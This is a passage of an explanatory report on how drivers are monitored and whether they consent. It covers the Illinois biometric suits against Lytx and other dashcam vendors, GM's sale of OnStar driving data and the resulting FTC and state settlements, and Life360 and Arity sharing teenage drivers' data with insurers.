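Joshua Lewis drove for Maverick Transportation, which fitted a Lytx DriveCam to his truck around October 2020. In November 2021 he sued both companies in an Illinois state court, on behalf of himself and other drivers. He said neither company had told him in writing that it was collecting his face geometry, or asked for his consent.

The *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that Lytx's privacy policy excluded data Lytx processed for its clients and referred people to those clients. If so, a driver whose employer gave no explanation could not find one in Lytx's policy either.

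The companies moved the case to federal court in January 2022. Maverick settled separately and left the case in March 2023. That June, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to dismiss the claims against Lytx. In January 2025 the drivers' lawyers added two plaintiffs from other companies and asked her to approve a settlement. She approved it on 25 July 2025.

### Whether finding a face means scanning it

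The drivers say Lytx's software finds the face by locating points around the eyes, nose and mouth, then analyses it to detect whether the driver is smoking, eating or looking at a phone. They argue that measuring these points is a scan of face geometry, whatever the software does next. They also say that a thief who obtained the measurements could use them to track drivers or steal their identities.

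In a statement quoted in CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit*, Lytx denies that its system collects facial geometry and says the system "detects driving behaviors, not the identity of a driver". In court, the company argued that the Act covers only data used to identify someone, and that Lewis had not given it a name or address that could connect a scan to him.

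Nobody has tested either account of the software in court. The complaint's technical explanation comes largely from Lytx's marketing and general guides to face detection, not from Lytx's code. How the software works could matter because some gaze detectors do not locate facial landmarks, so two cameras could give the same distraction alert even though only one measures the face.

Judges have been more willing to rule on the legal argument. In *Memorandum and Order*, Rosenstengel (2023) held that Lewis did not have to claim that Lytx used the data to identify him. In her reading, the Act is meant to let people know how a company will use their data before they hand it over.

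Judge Edmond Chang reached a similar conclusion in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, issued in March 2024 in a case against Omnitracs, another camera supplier. He noted that the Act explicitly defines a scan of face geometry as a biometric identifier. He found it harder to decide whether the scans were also "biometric information", but accepted for the time being that judging a driver's attentiveness requires identifying the driver. That last step is weak, because software can detect that a driver is looking down without identifying them.

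A federal appeals court in California has since given camera companies a better argument. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the court ruled that the Act did not cover the "face signatures" Meta computed from photographs, because these strings of numbers could reveal at most a person's age and gender and could not identify anyone. It relied on evidence about how the signatures worked, according to Lewis Brisbois' *2024 BIPA Developments*. The same law firm's *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* reports that an Illinois federal judge later followed this reasoning in a case against Samsung, and also held that a company must actually receive or access the data. That second requirement could help a vendor whose camera analyses the face inside the cab and sends only an alert.

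In June 2025 Judge Manish Shah let a lawsuit by drivers against HMD Trucking, an Illinois company, proceed. Land Line's *Judge won’t toss truckers’ lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025) quotes his view that a company need not have identified anyone, so long as the scan "is capable of identifying an individual". The drivers had alleged that HMD's system linked face data to particular drivers.

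This leaves open who must be able to identify the person scanned. Ferrero reports that some courts since *Zellmer* have asked whether the company that collected the data could do so. She argues that it should be enough if anyone could, because otherwise a company could collect face scans without names and pass them to someone who has the names.

An employer can usually tell who is driving a truck from the schedule, without using the driver's face. A fairer test of whether the camera's data identifies a driver would ignore the schedule and check whether the stored measurements could pick one driver out of a group. A detailed set of facial landmark positions might pass this test, but a record containing only "looking down, 2:14 pm" would not. The answer would therefore depend on what each camera calculates and keeps, which a court could establish only by examining the software.

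The rulings against Lytx, Omnitracs and HMD all came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. They mean that drivers can sue if a camera scans their face geometry, but they do not establish that any of these cameras does so.

### Who was paid, and how much

Lytx's $4.25 million settlement covered anyone who drove in Illinois between October 2016 and January 2025 with a DriveCam that used AI to predict distraction. *Final Approval Order* (Rosenstengel, 2025) awarded the lawyers a third of the fund, about $1.42 million, plus $63,000 in expenses. Lewis and the other two named drivers received $10,000 each. Half of the money left after costs went to Illinois residents and half to drivers from other states.

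The class sizes and predictions below come from FreightWaves' *Drivers settle class action with Lytx over in-cab surveillance, data gathering*, and the results come from its later report, *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*.

| | Illinois residents | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number covered | 25,000 | 60,000 |
| Predicted payment if 10% claimed | $511 | $213 |
| Drivers who claimed | 2,061 (8%) | 1,538 (3%) |
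| Actual payment, approximately | $631 | $845 |

The lawyers had expected Illinois residents to receive more than twice as much as other drivers. The residents received less than that because a larger share of them filed claims.

The payments were larger than the $47 to $189 that the settlement's supporters cited from other cases under the Act, but only because 96% of the drivers did not claim. Divided among all 85,000 drivers, the fund comes to $50 each before legal fees, or 5% of the minimum award for a proven violation.

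Rosenstengel noted that nobody had objected or opted out, but this is weak evidence that drivers approved, because only about 22.5% of them were contacted, according to FreightWaves. The settlement bars every covered driver from suing Lytx over the same claims, so thousands of drivers probably gave up a right to sue over missing consent without knowing it.

Samsara's cameras, by contrast, had an optional feature called Camera ID, which allegedly used facial recognition to identify drivers, according to vLex's *Class Action BIPA Lawsuit Against Manufacturer Of Dashcam Technology Moves Forward*. Samsara could hardly argue that this feature identified nobody. Its defence was that it required customers to certify twice that their drivers had signed consent forms before it switched the feature on. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that in November 2022 a state judge accepted this defence in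 a separate case and dismissed the claims against Samsara without a written opinion.

*$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* describes terms much like Lytx's, plus a year of free privacy service. A judge gave preliminary approval in June 2025 and set the final hearing for October. Samsara's fund was slightly smaller than Lytx's, even though Samsara's camera allegedly did identify drivers. The size of a fund also depends on how many people it covers, so the smaller fund does not show that the drivers had a weaker case. Lewis's employer had settled separately, and Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement* reports that Lily Transportation, the employer in the Samsara case, did too.

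Both sides had reasons to settle: Lytx risked an $85 million judgment, at $1,000 for each of 85,000 drivers, and the drivers risked getting nothing if the court followed *Zellmer*. Lytx admitted no wrongdoing, and under Rosenstengel's order nobody can use the settlement as evidence that Lytx broke the law. The next driver to sue a camera company will have to argue the face-geometry question from the beginning.

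Several other cases could still provide an answer:

- **Netradyne**, which makes Amazon's van cameras, faced a suit in January 2022 over cameras in a furniture retailer's trucks, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported. Neither a ruling nor a settlement appears to have followed publicly.
- **Omnitracs** lost its attempt to have the case dismissed in March 2024. It had earned only $2,078 in Illinois from sales of the camera hardware.
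- **Gemini Motor Transport**, which used Lytx cameras, must face a claim by one of the drivers in the Lytx settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System* (2025).
- **HMD Trucking** faces a possible class of several hundred drivers.

Gemini and HMD also argue that federal transport law overrides the Illinois Act. The judges did not accept this argument at an early stage, but a later ruling for the companies could end truckers' claims without deciding whether the cameras scan faces.

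### What a signature achieves

If Maverick had given Lewis a consent form, he might have had little choice but to sign it. The Act's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can apparently turn away a driver who refuses. Changing jobs may not help, since driver-facing cameras are now standard in many fleets (Klepper, 2026, *It’s about safety, not a peep show*). In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a defence lawyer advises employers to get the signature during onboarding, ideally on the first day. By then a new driver may already have left their previous job.

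The strongest case for the Act rests on its requirements other than consent. Companies must tell drivers in writing what the camera analyses and how long they will keep the data, which Lewis said he never learned. The deadline for deleting the data and the ban on selling it apply even if a driver signed reluctantly. Written notice can also help a union bargain over the terms before its members sign, although a driver acting alone has much less leverage.

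The threat of lawsuits has also changed at least one product. In March 2025 Lytx introduced an option that turns off its in-cab AI when a truck enters Illinois and turns it back on when the truck leaves. This avoids the legal risk, but drivers lose alerts for phone use and unfastened seat belts, along with whatever protection those alerts provide. The camera may still record ordinary video.

The security company Loomis agreed to pay $331,100 to people who had driven its camera-equipped vehicles in Illinois "without first signing a written consent", according to Claim Depot's *Loomis Armored $331K Driver BIPA Class Action Settlement*. Each could claim about $550. A colleague who had signed the form would get nothing, even if the same camera had filmed both of them. Signing the form would not have made the alerts more accurate or given either driver a way to appeal against them.

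Consent would mean more if drivers could refuse face analysis and keep their jobs. Employers could still use a road-facing camera to coach drivers who refused, but they would lose a way to detect phone use, and those drivers might include some of those most likely to use a phone while driving. Lawmakers who consider that risk too great could openly require the cameras and regulate how employers use them, instead of relying on a signature that drivers cannot realistically withhold.

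### Other states and other drivers

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on biometric data or privacy. Ferrero counts 13 states that considered biometric privacy bills in 2024, and calls the Illinois Act the country's most powerful such law. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns that wiretap, biometric and notice laws vary by state, so one company-wide policy may not be enough for fleets that cross state lines.

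Wiretap laws matter when a camera records sound. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent. In those states, a driver's signed consent may not cover a passenger or someone on a hands-free call. Amazon's van cameras do not raise this problem because they record no audio. Some states, including New York and Connecticut, also require employers to notify workers about some kinds of electronic monitoring, but notice alone does not give a worker the right to refuse.

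Rules for employers do not help people who encounter these cameras outside work. In July 2026 a woman found a Lytx DriveCam in the Audi a dealer had lent her while her car was being repaired, according to Carscoops' *Woman Says Her Audi Loaner Came With An AI Camera*. One lens faced her, and the device gave spoken warnings about her driving. She works in healthcare and said she could no longer take calls about patients while in the car, even hands-free, because the camera might record them.

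It was unclear whether the dealer or Audi had installed the camera, and Audi said it was looking into it. Carscoops, citing TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026), notes that companies often argue that people consent to such cameras by driving the vehicle. This is a poor substitute for asking, because someone who notices the lens only after leaving their own car at the garage has already lost the easiest chance to refuse. If the camera scanned face geometry in Illinois, the Illinois Act would at least require written notice and a release, because it protects customers and strangers as well as employees.

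Fleet cameras also film people in other vehicles, who have no opportunity to consent. A lawsuit filed in California in July 2026 accuses Motive of secretly using its fleet software to run a licence-plate surveillance network "on a massive scale", according to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*. If the allegation is true, a truck driver's consent form would not protect other motorists.

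## General Motors and the sale of driving data

General Motors (GM) collected driving data with equipment built into people's own cars, which is less visible than a camera in a truck, and sold the data to companies that supply insurers. Some owners found out only when an insurer raised their premium or refused to cover them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalized an order against GM in January 2026, and 36 attorneys general announced a $220 million settlement with the company that October. GM admitted no wrongdoing in either case.

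### From the car to the insurer

GM launched OnStar in 1996 so that drivers could reach an operator in an emergency. With the 2015 model year, it began fitting cars with a faster mobile connection, which could also send detailed driving data to the company. In 2016 it added OnStar Smart Driver, which it presented as a way for customers to review their driving, with badges to earn and "streaks" to keep up.

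The FTC's *Complaint* describes two programs that collected data in the cars:

| | Location stream | Driving events |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About nine million with OnStar, at its largest | Those enrolled in Smart Driver |
| Data | Position, heading, speed and time | Hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 mph and seat belt use, with the place and time |
| Frequency | Every three seconds while the ignition was on | Whenever an event occurred |
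| Buyers | Wejo, a British data company, and later Jacobs, an American consultancy | Verisk, LexisNexis, Wejo and Jacobs |
| Main uses | Transport planning, advertising analysis, choosing sites for shops | Files for insurers, from Verisk and LexisNexis |

Public statements often merge GM's location data with its data on driving events. Insurance Journal's *General Motors Settles With FTC Over Sharing Driver Data* (2025) quotes Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, as saying that GM had sold location and behaviour data "sometimes as often as every three seconds". In the complaint, that rate applies to the location data, which went to Wejo and Jacobs, while the insurance files came from the driving events.

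The location data still revealed a lot about drivers. A car driven for an hour a day would send about 438,000 readings a year. GM's contracts required coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres. Ordinary car GPS is accurate only to a few metres, but that is enough to show which clinic or church someone visited. One car's data showed it circling a hospital car park.

Verisk and LexisNexis are consumer reporting agencies, companies that compile files on individuals and sell them to insurers, lenders or employers. GM signed a contract with Verisk in December 2016 and with LexisNexis in August 2019. GM sent both companies each customer's name, address and vehicle identification number (VIN) along with the driving events. A file typically covered six months. LexisNexis listed every event separately with its date and time, and some customers found hundreds of entries.

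Volvoikar (2026) names one driver, Temeika Clay, whose premium rose 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving, or about three a day if they covered six months. GM also sent LexisNexis a record each time a driver switched the ignition on or off, so the total may include ordinary trips. The count reflects how closely GM tracked her car and doesn't measure how badly she drove. Other factors may also have contributed to the premium increase.

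The data the FTC lists do not include a reason for each event, so a driver who braked hard to avoid a child would get the same entry as one who braked hard after tailgating. GM's customers had no video to show that a stop was unavoidable, and often did not know that a file on their driving existed. Disputing the file's accuracy would probably not have helped if the hard stop had really happened.

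Drivers suing GM allege that both agencies turned the events into driving scores. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), they also allege that Verisk paid GM royalties when it sold insurers access to its database, and that LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum annual sum if GM supplied data from a large enough share of the cars it sold that year. By 2022, the drivers say, LexisNexis had contracts with insurers covering 42% of the American car insurance market.

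GM reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from the two agencies, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers in the states' case at nearly 10.3 million, so the agencies' payments would work out to about $2 per driver. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring cost the average insurance customer far more than that, $93, in lost privacy and inconvenience.

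Selling the data without drivers' knowledge also lost much of the possible safety benefit. The insurance customers Jin and Vasserman studied drove more carefully when they knew that a discount depended on it, but a GM owner who thought the only reward was a badge had no financial reason to brake more gently. Smart Driver's feedback may still have helped some drivers, but GM does not appear to have published evidence of this.

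### Three screens at the dealership

Most of the consent problem arose during a few minutes at the dealership, when GM tried to enrol people who had just bought or leased a car. According to the FTC, these customers went through three screens.

The first asked them to accept OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that declining would deactivate "all services", including automatic crash response. GM did not explain what else would stop working, so they could not tell which other features of their new car they would lose.

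The 2018 privacy statement could have misled even a customer who read every word. It mentioned usage-based insurance only as an example of a service that the customer had chosen or had authorised to request data. A careful reader would have concluded that no insurer would get any data until the customer asked.

The next screen combined Smart Driver with notifications such as low tyre pressure warnings and theft alarms. It had one button to accept both and one to decline both, so a customer who wanted the tyre warnings had to join Smart Driver. The screen did not mention that GM would sell the data. The final screen, which customers could take home as a printout, summarised their choices and listed "Notifications" but not Smart Driver.

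GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several notifications that help customers look after the vehicle, although it had nothing to do with maintenance. In other material, GM told customers that it collected the data "in order to provide you with your driving activity information" and that Smart Driver was not meant to assess whether they obeyed driving laws. Customers therefore had good reason to think of it as private feedback. They did press "I Accept", but they were accepting the service GM had described to them, not the sale of their driving data to Verisk and LexisNexis.

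The drivers' lawsuit alleges that GM rewarded dealers who activated OnStar and penalised those who failed to, and that dealership staff clicked through the screens themselves. If so, some customers may never have seen the screens, and clearer wording alone would not have solved the problem.

An honest version of GM's screen would have included a separate question about whether GM could send records of the customer's hard braking and speeding to a company that sells them to insurers, and a warning that premiums might rise. Few people would probably have agreed, since most customers in Jin and Vasserman's study turned down monitoring even when offered a discount.

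### People who drove but never enrolled

The car recorded events no matter who was driving, and the agencies matched them to the enrolled customer by VIN. Suppose a father enrols and his 17-year-old daughter borrows the car at weekends. Her hard stops go into his file, and nothing in the entry shows that she was driving. She never saw the enrolment screens. If she later asks an agency for her own file, those trips may not be in it.

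While the daughter is on her father's policy, an insurer could reasonably argue that everyone's driving is relevant to the price, because the policy covers the car and the household. But if she moves out and he then looks for a new insurer, his file may still describe her driving as his. The files usually covered six months, so the mistake would eventually disappear, but possibly not before he got a quote.

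The FTC's order requires consent from the "relevant" consumer but does not specify whether that includes a spouse or child who regularly drives the car. A consent screen at the dealership will normally reach only the buyer. GM could ask other regular drivers for consent through the car's display, or leave trips out of any individual's record when it cannot tell who was driving.

### What GM must now do

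The FTC's *Decision and Order* is dated 13 January 2026 and took effect on publication, though the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says it was finalised the following day. The order lasts 20 years. Its strictest term, which lasts five years, bars GM from giving location or driving-event data to consumer reporting agencies. Hetzner (2025), in *Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data*, points out that this applies even if the driver consents. After five years GM may resume such sales, but only with each customer's consent.

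For 20 years, GM generally needs "affirmative express consent" before it collects, uses or shares these data. It must explain what it collects, why, and who will receive it, in a notice separate from the privacy policy and terms of service. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can no longer tie Smart Driver to a tyre warning. GM may not make a car work worse to punish a driver for refusing, but it can withhold a feature that technically needs the data. These terms correct most of the faults in the old screens.

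GM does not need consent for several purposes:

- sending data to emergency responders, or answering a request from the driver or a safety-related signal from the car;
- complying with legal demands and defending itself against certain claims;
- investigating defects and cyberattacks, carrying out recalls, handling warranties and diagnosing faults;
- researching and improving products, but not marketing them.

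The research exception is probably the widest, because almost any study of how people drive could help improve a car. GM must remove identifying details before it gives research data to outsiders, but it may use identifiable data internally.

GM had 180 days to delete the driving data it already held, unless it needed the data for a purpose on a similar list or the customer agreed to let GM keep it. The order requires GM only to ask other companies to delete the data it sent them, and to stop sharing data with each company until that company confirms that it has received the request. A company could confirm receipt without deleting the data.

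Customers can also request a copy of their data, ask GM to delete it, and turn off location tracking if their car has the technology. Those who decline or leave OnStar can stop nearly all remote data collection, except for data needed for purposes such as safety fixes and software updates.

### Why the FTC kept the five-year ban

Seven people and organisations commented on the proposed order. Two trade groups, one for consumer data companies and one for insurers, asked the FTC to remove the ban on sharing data with consumer reporting agencies. They argued that the ban would hurt consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The data companies' group also said it would deprive people of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets them see and dispute their files.

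In its replies, the FTC (2026) said the ban was appropriate because GM had misrepresented what it would do with the data. It also noted that GM owners could still earn a discount by sending their driving data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car.

That is a good answer to the claim that the ban hurts careful drivers. Someone who installs an insurer's app knows who is collecting the data and has at least some idea of how it may affect the price. The trade groups' point about small insurers is more persuasive, since a company with few customers may struggle to build its own app but could buy data from a shared exchange. Still, a small insurer could hire a telematics supplier, and the ban affects only one carmaker for five years.

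The argument about the Fair Credit Reporting Act also has some merit. Many drivers learned that GM was selling their data because the Act required insurers to notify them when using a report to refuse cover or raise a price. But these rights helped drivers only after they had been harmed, so they are useful alongside consent but cannot replace it.

The FTC refused a request for refunds because the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining money for drivers in this case. It also told the car dealers' association that the order binds only the GM companies named in it. A dealer whose staff click through a consent screen would therefore not face penalties under the order.

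### GM's defence and the other cases

GM's main legal defence is that customers agreed to the collection and sharing of their data. According to the Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), GM argues that the OnStar terms and privacy statement permitted both. In public, GM has stressed that it has stopped the practice. It ended its agreements with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024, soon after *The New York Times* exposed the sales, and withdrew Smart Driver that June. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), it called Smart Driver "a product we discontinued in 2024".

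The terms are a weak defence for selling driving data for insurance use, given what the privacy statement implied about insurers. White & Case reports that, according to California's investigation, GM also used its privacy policy to assure customers that it sold neither their location data nor records of their driving.

GM controlled the enrolment screens, so Verisk and LexisNexis could argue that they relied on GM to obtain consent, much as Samsara relied on its customers to get drivers' signatures. Their arguments in court so far include a procedural one, that the complaint repeats 973 paragraphs of allegations in each of its 65 claims and does not separate what each defendant did. Judge Thomas Thrash rejected this argument in April 2026.

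The judge dismissed some of the drivers' other claims but let most proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026), GM must face claims under federal wiretap and stored-communications laws, and the two agencies must face claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The drivers' breach-of-contract claim against GM also survives. As in the Illinois camera cases, this was an early ruling, so the judge has not decided whether GM had consent. Riggall (2026), in *GM Must Face MDL Wiretap Claims Over OnStar Devices*, puts the proposed class at 16 million drivers. The case was still pending in early November.

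In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, which the California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes as the largest penalty so far under the state's consumer privacy law. The deal, which needed court approval, also bans GM from selling driving data to data brokers for five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026).

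The $220 million settlement followed on 29 October. It covers 35 states and the District of Columbia, as Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026) reports, and also requires GM to obtain express consent. It adds two requirements missing from the FTC's order. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* says that GM must have outsiders assess its privacy programme and must train and oversee dealers. One commenter on the FTC's order had asked for outside audits, but the FTC relied on its power to inspect records and on GM's own compliance reports.

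The two state settlements cost GM more than 11 times what it reportedly earned from Verisk and LexisNexis, so they should discourage other carmakers. But Michigan says the larger one provides no restitution for drivers. The state of Minnesota, for example, will receive about $7.1 million, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Any compensation for drivers who paid higher premiums would have to come from the private lawsuit.

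Texas sued separately in August 2024, alleging that GM had installed the technology in more than 14 million vehicles and sold data on more than 1.8 million Texans (Claims Journal, 2024). Texas also alleges that insurers were led to believe drivers had consented, Quartz reported. GM said it was reviewing the complaint and shared the state's interest in protecting privacy, according to CBT News' *Texas AG sues GM for allegedly selling driver data without consent*. No ruling or settlement in the case appears to be public.

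### What the order leaves untouched

The FTC's order does not apply to other carmakers, or to Verisk and LexisNexis. Texas's lawsuit grew out of an investigation into several manufacturers. The private lawsuit alleges that Verisk's contract required it to recruit other carmakers, and that LexisNexis promised GM extra royalties if certain manufacturers joined. If these allegations are true, the two companies were building industry-wide databases, and the order removes only one supplier. Other carmakers now know that the FTC may treat vague consent screens as deceptive, but the FTC would have to bring a separate case against each one.

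Deleting the data also does not undo decisions that insurers have already made. The order does not require an insurer that raised a premium in 2023 to recalculate it or refund the difference. A driver whose policy was cancelled may have to disclose the cancellation when applying to other insurers, long after the data has been deleted. Insurers may also have used the data to estimate how strongly hard braking predicts claims, and they can keep using those estimates to price other people's policies.

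The order's consent requirement and five-year ban do not cover vehicles that businesses, government bodies and rental companies buy or use, because its definition of a vehicle excludes them. If a plumbing company buys a Chevrolet van and accepts GM's terms, the order does not require GM to get consent from the plumber who drives it, even if the company agrees to share the data in return for cheaper insurance. Other laws or the company's contract with GM may limit how the data is used or shared, but the Illinois Act would not, because it protects data about a driver's face rather than records of their braking.

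## Life360 and the tracking of teenage drivers by their parents

Life360 is a phone app that lets family members see one another on a map, and many parents use it to follow a teenager's driving. It tracks the phone, in any car and on foot, whereas GM's data came from one car, whoever was driving it. The Bull's *Life360 Shares Fall 15% On Earnings* (2026) reports 107.7 million monthly active users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 91.6 million that Rask Media's *Life360 (ASX:360) share price sinks 10% after 2025 Q3, Nativo acquisition* (2025) gives for a year earlier. These totals include parents and do not show how many users are teenage drivers. Life360's *Record Second Quarter Global Net Additions of 185 thousand Paying Circles* (2026) reports only 3.2 million paying "circles", the company's name for groups whose members share their locations.

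Life360 shows parents where their teenager's phone is and where it has been. For each drive, the app can also show the route, top speed, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use. The details available depend on the subscription. If the phone's sensors detect a possible crash, Life360 can arrange for emergency services to go to the location.

Life360's crash detection has to reveal a teenager's location only after a crash, and its driving reports can leave location out altogether, but its live map reveals it all day. For a teenager who drives for an hour a day, about 96% of the time the map covers has nothing to do with their driving.

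### Cars that set limits without a map

Some carmakers offer a teen-driver mode, and several of these modes don't tell parents where the car is.

| System | What it does in the car | What the parent learns | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford MyKey | Caps top speed and stereo volume, and mutes the stereo until front-seat belts are fastened | Little beyond the settings | Not shared |
| Chevrolet Teen Driver | Mutes the stereo until belts are fastened, warns above a chosen speed, and can cap top speed | A report card on the car's own screen, with distance, top speed and safety events | Not shared |
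| Hyundai Blue Link alerts | Does not limit the car | An alert if the car goes too fast, is out too late or leaves a chosen area | Shared when an alert requires it |
| Life360 | Does not limit the car | Driving reports and crash alerts | Shared continuously |

A speed cap works on every trip in the car, even if the parent never looks at a report. It also gives the parent and teenager less to argue about, because the car will not go faster. But a cap of 80 mph doesn't prevent speeding on slower roads or in a friend's car. A phone app can cover both situations, but it also tracks the teenager everywhere else.

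A carmaker can still receive information that parents do not see. A parent who chose Chevrolet's Teen Driver because it shared no location could still have accepted Smart Driver, offered by Chevrolet's manufacturer, GM, at the dealership.

### From an app permission to an insurer's score

In spring 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Life360 and two other apps were sharing driving data with Arity, a data company owned by the insurer Allstate. Arity used the data to make driving scores and sold them to insurers, according to an account of that report in Columbia Gorge News. Parents who install Life360 may not expect data to be shared outside the family.

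Arity supplied a software development kit, a package of ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Phone permissions normally apply to a whole app, not to each piece of code inside it. If a parent let Life360 use location for the family map, Arity's code could use the same permission without a second on-screen request. Texas alleges that Allstate and Arity therefore sought out apps that already used location, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The two companies allegedly paid developers millions of dollars to include the code.

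The fullest public description of the data is in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in a proposed class action. The drivers suing allege that the code read the phone's GPS and motion sensors and recorded when the user unlocked or held the phone. They say it then worked out the start, end and length of each trip and searched for events such as hard braking, speeding and distraction. They also say the companies collected names, addresses and phone numbers, which would let the companies match the record to a customer.

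Texas alleges that the code captured data every 15 seconds or less, which would produce at least 240 readings in an hour's drive. GM's location stream produced about 1,200 an hour, but GM did not know whether the driver was holding a phone.

Some apps gave users a reason to share driving data. The Record quotes a press release in which GasBuddy, an app for finding cheap petrol, said Arity would use driving behaviour and mileage to create a fuel savings score. A driver could reasonably want that score without wanting an insurer to have the data used to calculate it.

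### Passengers who look like drivers

A phone in a car measures the car's movement, so when the driver brakes hard, a passenger's phone slows down just as quickly as the driver's. If three teenagers with the same software share a car and the driver brakes hard twice, their phones could record six events, four of them in the passengers' files.

The drivers in the class action allege that Arity's code "had no way to reliably determine whether a person was driving". They say it recorded people as drivers when they were on a bus, in a taxi or on a roller coaster. Texas makes a similar point about passengers in its complaint, according to Law360's *AG Watch Texas Is Entering New Privacy Enforcement Era*. No court has yet tested these claims against the software.

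Software can make an informed guess about whether a phone's owner is driving. It might check whether the phone has connected to the family car's Bluetooth, or whether the owner seemed to get in on the driver's side. Neither clue is conclusive, because a passenger can connect their phone to play music and a driver can get in on the passenger's side.

Mistaking passengers for drivers is likely to be a worse problem for teenagers, because they often ride with parents and friends. Suppose a 17-year-old makes 40 car trips in a month, 10 as the driver and 30 as a passenger, and an app identifies the role correctly 90% of the time. It will label nine of the driving trips correctly, but also label three of the passenger trips as driving. A quarter of the 12 trips in the teenager's driving record will be someone else's driving.

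Phone use makes the error more serious. If this teenager texts on every trip as a passenger but never uses the phone while driving, the record will show phone use on three of 12 drives, all of them trips the teenager took as a passenger. The teenager can explain, but a parent who installed the app because they doubted the teenager's honesty may not believe it.

An insurer is even less likely to find out. GM's files had the opposite weakness, since they identified the car but not the driver. Combining phone and car data could reduce both errors, but the resulting file would reveal more about the family than either source alone.

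### Texas's lawsuit

Texas sued Allstate and Arity on 13 January 2025. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Allstate and Arity* (2025), the Texas Attorney General's Office alleges that the companies unlawfully collected, used and sold the driving data of more than 45 million Americans, and that insurers used the data to justify higher premiums. That figure covers several apps and is not a count of Life360 users or teenagers. Texas sought up to $27,500 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Sued Over Unauthorized Collection of Driving Data* (2025).

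White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era in Data Privacy* describes the Texas suit as the first to enforce a state's comprehensive privacy law. The law requires companies to get informed consent before processing precise location data. A company that sells such data must also post a notice containing the words "We may sell your sensitive personal data". Before suing, the state must warn a company and give it 30 days to correct the violation. EFF says Arity received this warning and failed to act on it.

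In a statement quoted by KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*, Allstate replied that consumers share data through Arity-powered apps after "a clear notice and explicit opt-in process". It said that in return they can get emergency assistance, track their fuel efficiency and receive personalised insurance rates.

In April 2025 Judge Vince Santini dismissed the Texas case in a one-page order without deciding the question of consent. He found that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over the companies. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that Allstate is neither based nor incorporated in Texas, and that the judge found Arity lacked a meaningful presence there.

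A company can also be sued outside its home state if the case arises from what it did in the state where it is sued. In October 2025 Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals used this rule to let the state sue Yelp, a Californian review site, over notices on its pages for crisis pregnancy centres (TCJL, *15th Court of Appeals Texas Has Specific Jurisdiction Over Yelp*). Texas can reasonably argue that collecting data from phones travelling on its roads is at least as closely connected to the state as Yelp's notices were.

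The same court heard the Arity appeal on 21 May 2026. The justices seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026), but Chief Justice Scott Brister was openly sceptical of the argument that Texas had to sue in Illinois. The State of Texas's (2025) filing in the appeal lists only Arity as the opposing party, so a win for the state might not bring Allstate back into the case.

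No decision appears to be public. *Texas Appeals Court Cancels Oral Arguments in Challenge to Hemp Rules* (Leggio, 2026) reports that voters removed all three of the court's justices in November 2026. If the justices do not rule before they leave, their successors will have to decide the case. The outcome matters to Texan families because only the attorney general can sue under the state's privacy law, so families cannot bring the same claim if the state loses.

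### The drivers' class action

The class action in Illinois combines 15 private lawsuits. Its 39 named plaintiffs make 38 claims under federal law and the laws of 20 states. In March 2026 Judge Jeremy Daniel dismissed some claims but let most proceed.

The companies argued that the drivers had consented, and submitted privacy policies and registration screens as evidence. Daniel refused to consider these yet, because the two sides disagreed about which versions had applied and whether each driver had accepted them. He did consider the permission request quoted in the complaint, in which Life360 asked for location and motion data to run the app and warned that it might share location for purposes such as "research, tailored advertising, and analytics".

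Daniel found that this warning, read in the drivers' favour, could suggest the data would not affect insurance premiums. That seems right, because a parent might take "tailored advertising" to mean advertisements for tyres, and accept it without expecting a higher insurance bill. Allstate may still show that the full policies were clearer, but few people read a privacy policy while setting up a family map.

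The ruling also shows how awkwardly the existing laws fit this kind of tracking:

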